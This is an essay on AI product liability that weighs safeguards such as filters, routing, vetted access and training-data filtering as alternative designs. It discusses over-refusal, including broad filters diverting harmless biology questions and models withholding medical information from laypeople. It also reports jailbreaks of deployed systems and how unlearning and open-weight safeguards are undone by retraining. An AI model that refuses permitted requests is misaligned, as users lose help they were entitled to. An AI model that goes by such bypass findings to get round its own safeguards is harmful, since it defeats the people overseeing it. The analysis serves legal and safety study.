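According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Jailbreaking has become harder, at least for biological weapons. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get around one leading system's safeguards, but more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Safeguards were much weaker in other subjects and from some other companies. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* still reported major safety gaps in every leading model the institute had tested.

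A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would probably stop a curious amateur, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It wouldn't deter a well-funded criminal group, and anyone who finds a jailbreak can share it. In February 2026, AISI announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Filters can still count as an alternative design despite these results. The guard in the saw example prevented only two of every three injuries and was still worth its $25. But people who attack a filter adapt to it, so its success rate in last year's test may overstate how well it would have protected a victim. The plaintiff also has to show that the filter would probably have stopped this intruder, which is hard if the intruder was skilled.

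Comparative fault reduces damages when someone else shares the blame. The R Street Institute expects it to remain a strong defense for developers whose users defeat safeguards. That makes sense when the user is the person who got hurt. But when a user defeats a safeguard to break into a company's network, the company had no part in defeating it. In some states a jury could still assign part of the damages to the intruder, who will rarely be able to pay.

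### Routing risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that detect requests related to hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, an older and weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the system tells the user. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, this happens in less than 5% of sessions.

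The user loses less from a false alarm under this arrangement than under outright refusal, because a fairly capable model still answers. But false alarms are common. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless, and at first they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry.

In Anthropic's own tests, the filters kept Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, though nobody was trying to evade them. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. AISI made progress toward one in a brief early test.

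Three days after Fable's launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

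Anthropic also found that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws. If so, the new classifier might not pass a risk-utility test, because it inconvenienced many programmers to withhold help that an attacker could get elsewhere. A court would want someone other than Anthropic to confirm this, although US government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were very strong.

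Whether Fable with routing is a safer version of the same product depends on the customer. It performs about as well as the unfiltered model in more than 95% of sessions, but Anthropic warns security professionals on its help page to expect high rates of diversion. Routing is therefore easy to accept as an alternative design for a general assistant, but not for a security tool.

### Limiting a model to vetted users

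Anthropic responded to this problem by offering the same underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted, and only vetted organizations can use it.

The company had taken this approach further in April, when it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. About 50 partners had access at first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June, and the company was adding about 150 more partners.

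Restricted release is the easiest of these measures to prove feasible, since it requires vetting customers but no new technology. Its main drawback is that anyone who isn't approved goes without the model. The protection also lasts only until openly available models catch up. AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

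The value of restricting access depends on what else is available. Suppose an unprotected public release would cause $1 billion of expected harm a year:

| Measure | Harm prevented per year | Cost per year, including lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | $800 million | $100 million |
| Vetted users only | $950 million | $600 million |

Either measure is better than nothing. Once the filter exists, though, switching to vetted users would prevent only another $150 million of harm and cost another $500 million, so a design test wouldn't require it. If the filter won't be ready for three months, restricting access in the meantime prevents about $238 million of harm and costs $150 million, so the developer should do it. Anthropic followed roughly this sequence between April and June.

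A court might still decide that an access limit isn't part of a product's design, because a manufacturer that sells a chemical only to licensed buyers hasn't changed the chemical. Ordinary negligence fits claims about access limits better, as it does claims about poor testing. The AI LEAD Act's definition of design covers training and testing but doesn't obviously cover access, while the Future of Life Institute's model bill lists access as a separate factor.

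### A rival's safeguard as evidence

The safer design must have been practical when the developer released the product, so the release date matters. In April, Anthropic considered no existing safeguard good enough for a public release of a model like Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company released such a model less than three months later.

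Suppose a competitor had released an equally capable model in May with only refusal training. A victim would struggle to prove that the competitor could have had Anthropic's June filters by then. She could more easily point to the restricted release in April, or to the general method Sharma and colleagues published the year before.

AISI's findings weaken any reply from the competitor that its model and customers were different. The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and it attributes differences in resistance mostly to how much effort companies put into their defenses. Anthropic, for instance, doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before Fable's launch by moving staff from other teams. A jury can count such effort as a cost, but a developer that declined to make the effort can't credibly claim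 that the safeguard was impossible.

Some rivals' precautions are stronger evidence of a reasonable alternative design than others. The US government decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 during the same period, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. This is evidence that a second developer could limit access, but a company's compliance with the government doesn't prove that the limit's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

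### The developer's own later improvements

Developers constantly improve their filters, so a plaintiff would want to show the jury a better filter released a month after her injury. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars her from using it to prove negligence or a design defect. One reason is that a company may improve a product that was already reasonable. The more important reason is that companies might hesitate to improve their products if each improvement could be used against them.

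The rule has large gaps. The plaintiff can use the later filter to prove that an earlier one was feasible, but only if the developer disputes this, and a careful defense lawyer will concede the point to keep the evidence out. The rule also doesn't cover changes the developer made before the injury, even if they came after the product went on sale. Suppose an intruder gets malicious code from a model in May, the developer adds a better filter in June, and the intruder uses the code in July. The rule doesn't exclude evidence of the June filter, because the developer added it before the break-in.

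Most federal courts apply the rule only to the defendant's own improvements, so a rival's later filter may be admissible. But a filter that came after the release is weak evidence of what was practical at the time.

California's courts, where many of the chatbot cases are, are more generous to plaintiffs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that California's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims over defective products. The court doubted that a mass manufacturer would risk more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to avoid creating evidence.

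### Excessive refusal as a defect

In most design cases, wrongly refused requests are part of the cost of the safeguard that the plaintiff wants. Suppose 100 of every million requests are seriously harmful, and a filter catches 95 of them but also blocks 0.05% of the rest. About 500 of the requests it blocks, or roughly five in six, are then harmless. If each wrongful refusal costs the user $1 in inconvenience, the filter is worthwhile if stopping a harmful request is worth more than about $5.

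But sometimes a refusal does much more than $1 of harm. Gringras argues in *Defensive AI* that withholding medical information from ordinary users can itself be a design defect. He tested six frontier models and found that they gave self-described physicians critical information that they withheld from laypeople. In his example, a woman describes symptoms that suggest a tumor near the brain. The chatbot tells her that headaches are common and screens strain the eyes, and she doesn't see a doctor.

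Gringras thinks the alternative design is unusually easy to prove because the same product already uses it. This strongly supports the claim that the design is feasible, but gives less support to the claim that it is safer overall, since a physician can spot a wrong answer that would mislead a patient. The plaintiff would also have to show that the fuller answer would have sent her to a doctor in time. His argument is strongest when the model falsely reassures a patient, and weaker when it openly declines to answer and tells her to seek care.

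Most people whom a filter wrongly blocks will have no claim. A security engineer who gets a weaker model's answer, for example, loses time, which tort law rarely compensates. Liability therefore pushes developers mainly toward refusing more. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* warns that developers may resort to blunt tools that block whole subjects because they can't review every output in advance.

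Fable's biology filter was similarly broad, although Anthropic attributes this to fear of misuse, not of lawsuits. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company narrowed the filter in August 2026, cutting biology-related diversions by about 85%. The company says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. If so, the broad filter may have been reasonable in June but unreasonable by the end of the year.

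### Geistfeld's perfection tax

Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, argued in July 2026 that current law could punish developers for adding safeguards. The Restatement (Third) imposes strict liability for manufacturing defects, meaning any departure from the intended design, and extends that rule to malfunctions. An airbag's designers specify the physical conditions under which it should inflate. If it works as specified and a passenger still gets hurt, it hasn't malfunctioned.

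A developer typically gives an AI safeguard a goal, such as "filter harmful content". Geistfeld reasons that the intended design is then the safe outcome itself, so every harmful output that gets through departs from that design, and the developer would be strictly liable for it. Geistfeld calls this liability a "perfection tax".

How much the tax would discourage a safeguard depends on how many injuries the safeguard prevents. Suppose an unfiltered model would lead to 100 injuries worth $1 million each, and 30% of victims could prove a design defect. The developer would expect to pay $30 million. A filter that prevents 90 of the injuries would cut the bill to $10 million, even if all ten remaining victims win. A filter that prevents only half of them would spare 50 people but raise the bill to $50 million if all the remaining victims win. Leaving aside the filter's own cost, the tax deters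 a developer only when the share of injuries that get past the filter exceeds the share of victims who would have won without it. A new safeguard in a subject such as hacking could easily let through that large a share.

The premise is questionable, though, because developers don't generally intend their filters to be perfect. When Anthropic launched Fable, it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly. Its engineers also choose how strict each filter is, knowing that it will miss some harmful requests, so a miss that the chosen setting allows seems to be part of the plan.

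A setup error that Sharma and colleagues found during their contest is closer to a real departure from the intended design. It kept the system from cutting off an answer as soon as the classifier flagged it. Courts could treat that error as a malfunction without treating every jailbreak as one.

Geistfeld proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A of the Restatement (Second), under which a product is defective if it malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. A court would decide whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expected. Consumers who have received an adequate warning don't expect a filter to catch everything, so a single failure wouldn't prove a defect.

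This would remove the tax, but it gives a lot of weight to warnings. A developer could fit a poor filter, describe its weaknesses frankly and argue that nobody expected better. Geistfeld's other work limits this problem. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss scholarship, he separates malfunctions, where consumers have settled expectations, from design defects. His casebook, *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, notes that most courts now use risk-utility analysis within the consumer expectations test. A victim could therefore still argue that a better filter was worth its cost, regardless of the warning.

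Like the consumer expectations test, the remedy works poorly for people who never used the product. When an intruder shuts down a hospital's network, the hospital's staff haven't read the developer's warning. Courts would have to consider what bystanders may reasonably expect, and to do that they would again have to weigh risks against precautions.

Ramakrishnan would instead put a malfunction rule inside negligence law, for models whose behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. The rule might cover an agent that hacks a company on its own initiative. A filter that misses a cleverly disguised request doesn't resemble wrongdoing in the same way, so his version should create less of a perfection tax.

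### Downloadable weights

Almost none of this protection remains when a developer publishes a model's weights. AISI explains that people can train out the refusals and switch off any separate filters. The developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded or route requests it never sees. AISI's experts got past the safeguards of open-weight models very quickly.

A developer could still add refusals and a filter before publishing the weights, and these would stop casual misuse by people who run the model without modifying it. But they would prevent little of the harm that a determined criminal could do, because the criminal could remove them. Proposing them as the safer design would therefore not help that criminal's victim. The developer could foresee their removal, so showing that it included them would do little for its defense.

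For a plaintiff suing over an open-weight model, the best alternative design would be the same model hosted on the developer's servers. The developer would answer that people choose an open-weight model because they can run and modify it themselves, so a hosted version is a different product. Alternatively, the plaintiff could argue that the developer should have kept the dangerous ability out of the weights, for example by filtering the training data.

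## Can removing a capability count as a reasonable alternative design?

Removing a dangerous ability changes the product itself, so it fits the usual idea of an alternative design better than an access limit does. Developers can try to do this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training a finished model to forget it, or arranging the training so that the knowledge collects in parts of the model that they can switch off. The evidence so far is strongest for filtering, but most of it comes from tests of biology knowledge in models much smaller than the ones frontier developers sell.

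### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without hazardous biology. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents passed and needed no further check.
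2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

The classifier used about 0.8% as much computing power as training the model. But for most of the training, the researchers used a cruder filter that dropped every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the total.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions about hazardous biology. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, and so couldn't use the other options as clues, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

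Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect on a broader subject. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a medium-sized model's training data. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Its ordinary abilities, including harmless chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly.

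Choosing a filter was hard because the classifier that best recognized synthetic examples of harmful text did not help on real training data. Adding it to the filter slightly raised the model's score on the weapons test.

Developers can filter more precisely by removing individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and got slightly worse at biology.

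Rathi and Radford also trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions. The best of them refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts with a finished model. In a common version called RMU, the developer collects one set of texts for the model to forget and another for it to keep. The developer then trains the model further so that its internal activity becomes random noise when it processes the first set but stays the same when it processes the second. This is far cheaper than training a new model, and a developer can do it after a capability evaluation reveals a problem.

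Knowledge that a model has unlearned is easy to restore. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which training an unlearned model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. This suggests that existing methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but had no such effect on the filtered models. Companies often download open-weight models to train them on their own documents, and they could remove this safeguard by accident. Circuit breaking would therefore be a poor alternative design for such models.

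### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

A third approach is to control where in the model the knowledge goes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) demonstrated it on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model that they trained on Wikipedia. It works as follows:

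1. The developer reserves a small part of each layer of the model for the subject.
2. When the model reads text with a biology label, the training changes only the reserved parts.
3. When it reads text that is clearly about something else, the reserved parts are off and the training changes only the rest. Text without a clear label can change everything.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parts to zero.

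The method has a price, since the model needed about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. The results were close to those from filtering the training data at every model size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Producing five versions by filtering would have taken five training runs.

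The modules also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When half of the training data had no label, the model with modules switched off was about as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered model was about as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. A likely reason is that once a module has begun to specialize in virology, unlabeled virology text mostly changes that module too.

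The method remains experimental. Anthropic collaborated on the research and describes it in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which says the company hasn't used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

### How far the abilities came back

The least encouraging result concerns protein models, which learn from protein sequences the way language models learn from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained some of these models without any viral proteins. Filtering made their largest model clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but left it about as good on other proteins. Training it on the missing proteins then restored the lost ability for less than $80 of computing.

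| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Subject and method | Effect on other abilities | Recovery after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology, filtering | No loss seen outside biology | Resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium", no figure given | Weapons of mass destruction, filtering | No significant loss | Not tested |
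| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine, token filtering | Slight loss in biology | Took 13 times as much text as after unlearning |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology, reserved parts | 5–6% more computing for the same ability | 350 steps, compared with 50 after unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Four subjects, modules | Close to filtering | About as resistant as filtering to a small amount of retraining |
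| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins, filtering | Almost none | Almost complete, for under $80 |

The recovery figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different models, subjects and amounts of text. But unlearning did worst wherever they tested it alongside another method.

### The date that counts

Section 2(b) is about what was practical when the developer released the model, but a developer has to choose its training data well before then. The Supreme Court of Texas faced a related problem in *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980). A man fell out of his fishing boat, which circled back and killed him with its propeller. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch to stop the engine when the driver fell out. The court allowed evidence that such switches weren't generally available when the seller sold the boat, and the seller won.

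A plaintiff could probably show that a method for filtering hazardous biology from training data was available by August 2025, when O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. both published their results. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of a new open-weight model, and apparently from that of its older GPT-4o. This suggests that at least one large company could use the method earlier.

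The test is harder to apply to a model that was already in training when the method appeared. Suppose filtering the data beforehand would have cost $1 million, retraining the finished model would cost $100 million, and the filter would prevent $50 million of expected harm. Leaving out the filter is a defect if the court uses the $1 million cost, but not if it uses the $100 million cost.

Using the cost of removing a capability after training would reward a developer for starting without a filter. A carmaker presumably couldn't defend a dangerous design just by pointing out that it had already built the factory. But using the cost of filtering from the start seems unfair if the method didn't exist when training began, or if nobody could have foreseen that the model would acquire the skill.

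This timing is a problem for a capability-based duty, because testers can't demonstrate a model's capability until the model exists, and by then filtering costs more. A duty to filter would therefore have to be based on tests of earlier models or competitors' models. Modules that can be switched off would ease the problem, since the developer could test the whole model and then decide which ones to leave on. The developer would still have to choose which subjects the modules cover before training.

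### Proof from small models

A plaintiff suing over a frontier model would have to rely on experiments with much smaller models, and judges can be strict about such extrapolation. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals he had worked with, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received huge doses. The US Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony, because the gap between the data and the conclusion was too large.

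The AI experiments are better evidence than a single small study because some of them show a trend. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues each trained models of several sizes and found that filtering made a bigger difference in bigger models.

But the trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Roland and colleagues don't know how well their modules would work after post-training. This matters a great deal for hacking because models gain so much of their programming skill in post-training.

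The tests were also indirect. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge rather than weapons knowledge, and several of the groups mainly measured how well a model predicts text. The trial with beginners in a biology laboratory showed that even a model that scores high on written questions may not provide practical help.

The most convincing evidence would be a pair of the developer's own models, trained with and without the filter, with test results for both the dangerous subject and ordinary work. Chen and colleagues produced such a pair, so it's reasonable to think other large developers could too. A court would also want to know how much work it takes to restore the ability, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

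Plaintiffs would usually need a court order to get these records. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers' published documentation often omits how much data they filtered. A company's general statement that it filters its data proves little either way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes filters for personal data and sexual content but defers filters tailored to individual harms.

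Because the burden of proof differs, these gaps would mostly hurt the plaintiff under section 2(b) and the developer in California.

### Biology and hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. If so, filtering would do little about a chatbot that encourages delusions.

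Hazardous virology fits this description fairly well. Most of the dangerous details are in specialist papers, and a model can learn ordinary biology without them. But the separation isn't clean. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer using it at that setting would discard more harmless documents than hazardous ones.

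Hacking is much harder to separate from defensive work. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of tests, divides work on a software flaw into three phases: explaining the flaw, writing a proof of concept that demonstrates it (for example, by making the program crash), and writing an exploit that uses it to gain something, such as unauthorized access. Defenders need at least the first two phases, and attackers build on them to reach the third.

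A developer could remove published exploits from the training data, but a model that programs well and understands the underlying software flaws might work out the exploits itself. Removing enough data to prevent this could also make the model worse at finding and fixing flaws. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defense.

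Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on academic papers in the field and measured how well the model predicted such text. Their result doesn't settle the question, because a model could predict that text badly and still break into a network using what it had learned from ordinary code.

Anthropic has tried to reduce hacking ability in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarizes the results by saying that the model is about as good at hacking as the previous version, Opus 4.6, and more capable overall. That is some evidence that a developer can hold back one skill while improving others. It doesn't show how good at hacking the model would have been without this effort, or how easily someone could restore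 the skill.

### A safer version or a different product

The main drawback of removing a capability is that the model becomes less useful. If it loses too much usefulness, the court may decide that the plaintiff is describing a different product. The cost of computing is unlikely to decide these cases. If a training run costs $100 million, a filter that adds 0.83% costs $830,000, which is worth paying to avoid a $10 billion disaster if the filter reduces the chance of that disaster by more than about 1 in 12,000.

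The best argument that a filtered model is a safer version of the same product is that most customers would never notice the difference. Someone who uses an assistant to write letters and plan holidays doesn't need to know how to make a virus spread more easily. Specialists could have a fuller version. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. They found that the developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently.

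The best argument against counting removal as a reasonable alternative design is that people buy a general-purpose model because they can't predict what they will need. A doctor may have no use for detailed virology until there is an outbreak. The missing knowledge could also matter in ways standard tests don't detect, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge about their own filters. A fuller version for specialists helps only those who know they need it and can get approval.

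For hazardous biology, the first argument is probably stronger if the filter is narrow. Removing all medical knowledge, as Rathi and Radford did in their experiment, would take away something many people want from a chatbot. For hacking, the second argument is stronger, because programmers and security teams pay for the skill the plaintiff would want to remove. A court could still find that a customer service assistant without that skill was a safer version of the same product.

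### Open-weight models and outside information

Removal matters most for open-weight models, because users can undo their other safeguards. If the knowledge was never in the weights, an attacker has to teach it to the model rather than uncover it. O'Brien and colleagues report that people could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps of further training, whereas their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps.

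But training for 10,000 steps is not very expensive. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that longer training costs little, but think getting the text may be the real obstacle. The dataset they used for their attacks and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to create. Getting data is less of an obstacle for protein sequences, since most of the relevant ones are already public.

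A filter could therefore stop amateurs without stopping a well-organized group. That might be enough to justify the filter despite its drawbacks, but, like refusals, it wouldn't help the victim of a group that could easily have retrained the model.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the summaries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, raises the same concern about models that can search the internet.

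O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the model is an agent that can find hundreds of papers, combine them and act on the result.

The developer of a hosted model could connect the model to a database of hazardous research for approved users only. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to reason at length about a subject it never learned, which gives a classifier more chances to detect what the user is doing. A developer that has published the weights can't restrict what users connect to the model or check its reasoning.

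## How would the test come out for a particular model?

The model and numbers in this example are invented. Testers find that the model could help someone cause a $100 billion loss. The best estimate is that the model adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of such a loss each year, so the expected loss is $10 million a year.

The developer could add filters for $4 million a year or remove the capability for $12 million a year, including the lost value to customers and others. If the developer hosts the model, filters prevent 80% of the expected loss. If it publishes the weights, removal prevents 90% and filters prevent only 10%, because a determined criminal can switch the filters off. The success rates of real safeguards are much less certain.

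The risk-utility test compares what each safeguard costs with the loss it prevents, as in the Hand formula.

| Release and safeguard | Loss prevented per year | Cost per year | Must the developer add it? | Worth adding if the yearly chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted: filters | $8 million | $4 million | Yes | 1 in 20,000 |
| Hosted: removal, on top of filters | At most $2 million | $12 million | No | About 1 in 1,700 |
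| Open-weight: filters | $1 million | $4 million | No | 1 in 2,500 |
| Open-weight: removal | $9 million | $12 million | No | 1 in 7,500 |

For the hosted model, leaving out the filters is a defect. Once they are in place, only $2 million of expected loss remains, so removing the capability wouldn't be worth $12 million even if it worked perfectly.

The developer of the open-weight model doesn't have to add either safeguard. This result is uncomfortable because the model causes $10 million in expected loss, compared with $2 million for the hosted model with filters. The developer has escaped the duty by choosing a form of release in which cheap safeguards don't work. After a disaster, the victims would have no design claim unless they could show that the developer should have hosted the model.

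### Doubling the probability

Now suppose the chance is 1 in 5,000. Removing the capability from the open-weight model would prevent $18 million of expected loss, so the developer has to do it. Filters would prevent only $2 million and still aren't worth adding.

The model, the safeguards and the test results are unchanged. The verdict on removal changes at 1 in 7,500, which is too close to the original 1 in 10,000 for any expert to reliably tell the two apart.

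The result for the hosted model's filters is much less sensitive to the estimated chance. The developer could leave the filters out only if the chance were less than half the original estimate.

### The order of comparison

The order in which a court considers safeguards can also matter. If the chance is still 1 in 5,000 and removal also prevents 90% of the loss from the hosted model, removal would prevent $18 million of expected loss for $12 million when the model has no safeguards. A victim could therefore win by proposing it. But if the developer already has filters, only $4 million of expected loss remains, so removal isn't worth its $12 million cost.

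A developer that starts with removal gets the opposite answer. Removal leaves only $2 million of expected loss. Adding filters that stop 80% of that loss would save $1.6 million but cost $4 million, so the developer can leave them out.

Adding each design's cost to the loss it fails to prevent gives $8 million a year for filters alone and $14 million for removal alone. Filters alone are therefore better for society, but no victim could complain that the developer chose removal, since removal is safer. A court only has to decide whether the developer left out a worthwhile safeguard, whereas a regulator that tells developers what to build would need to compare whole combinations of safeguards.

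### Hosting as the safer design

Moving the open-weight model to the developer's servers and adding filters would cut its expected loss from $10 million to $2 million. The filters would cost $4 million, leaving a net saving of $4 million. At the original probability, publishing the weights is therefore a defect only if openness is worth less than $4 million a year.

This probably understates the case for hosting, because it assumes that both forms of release start with the same risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access to a hosted model and can exceed 1 for open weights, which people can copy, retrain and build into automated tools. With a factor of 2, the open-weight model's expected loss would be $20 million, and openness would have to be worth more than $14 million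 a year to justify releasing the weights.

Expert forecasts give some idea of how much hosting might help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4% if governments also required closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and screening of DNA orders. A victim could not attribute the whole improvement to hosting, because the experts judged these measures together and an AI developer can't screen another company's DNA orders.

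The legal difficulty is whether a hosted model is the same product. The closest precedent may be *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), which concerned a front-end loader with a removable steel frame that protected the driver. A shipping company took the frame off so the loader would fit between a ship's decks. Cipriano Shears was later driving the loader in a warehouse when another loader hit it from behind and badly injured him. Everyone agreed that the frame would have prevented his injuries, and a jury awarded his family $5.85 million in compensation.

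The Supreme Court of Texas reversed. Justice Gonzalez wrote that Shears had no evidence of a safer loader that could do the same range of jobs. Shears's expert had suggested selling different sizes of loader for different spaces, but hadn't explained how customers could afford several machines.

Open-weight models are similar, since some users want to be able to modify them, and the same ability lets criminals remove the safeguards. A Texas court could therefore reason that a hosted model can't do the same jobs. One weakness in the comparison is that Shears worked for the company that removed the frame, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted attack may have no connection to anyone who chose the model.

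New York's approach could be even harder on victims. In the light cigarette litigation, the Appellate Division looked to the consumers in the original product's market in *Rose v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*, and Judge Smith (2008) affirmed in *Adamo v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*. If the relevant market is people who download weights, few may accept a hosted substitute, but if it is everyone who wants an AI assistant, most probably would.

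### Whose benefits count

Deciding whether openness is worth $4 million a year requires choosing which benefits to count:

- Users lose something if they need to keep data on their own machines, work offline or modify the model. The loss is only the difference between this model and their next-best option, which might be another open-weight model.
- Other people lose something too. Besides helping safety researchers, open release can reduce the risks of concentrated market power, as Ramakrishnan points out.
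- The developer may lose money. It might have published the weights to increase demand for something else it sells, such as computing services. Lost profits don't count under section 2(b).
- Criminals lose the ability to remove safeguards, which obviously shouldn't count.

The same choice can reverse the verdict on removal. Suppose the $12 million cost consists of $2 million for training, $6 million of lost usefulness to customers and $4 million of losses to outsiders, such as patients who would have benefited from a customer's vaccine research. At the original probability, removal from the open-weight model prevents $9 million of expected loss. A court that counts only the developer's costs and the customers' losses would find removal worthwhile at $8 million, while a court that also counts outsiders' losses would reject it at $12 million.

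Ramakrishnan would count benefits to outsiders, and he worries that product liability's focus on consumers will lead courts to neglect outsiders' injuries. A court that ignored both the benefits and the injuries could do better than one that ignored only one of them. For example, a court that counted every injury to outsiders but none of their benefits would push developers to remove too many capabilities.

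### The hosted model in California

If both sides accept the numbers, the burden of proof under California's jury instruction CACI 1204 does not change the result for the hosted model, because filters are worth adding on those numbers.

The burden of proof could decide the case if nobody can show whether the yearly chance is above 1 in 20,000. As in the saw guard example, the developer would then lose in California, while the victim would lose in Texas, where a statute that the Fifth Circuit has quoted puts the burden on her.

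How jurors handle uncertainty could matter even more than who has the burden of proof. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 40% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. If they ask whether the risk is more likely than not above 1 in 20,000, they will conclude that it isn't, and the developer wins even in California. If they instead average the two risks, weighted by probability, they get about 1 in 2,500. At that risk, filters would prevent roughly $32 million of expected loss, and the victim wins even in Texas.

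Averaging is the better method because expected loss depends on the average. With averaging, a fairly unlikely but very high estimate can justify a safeguard that most experts think isn't worth the money.

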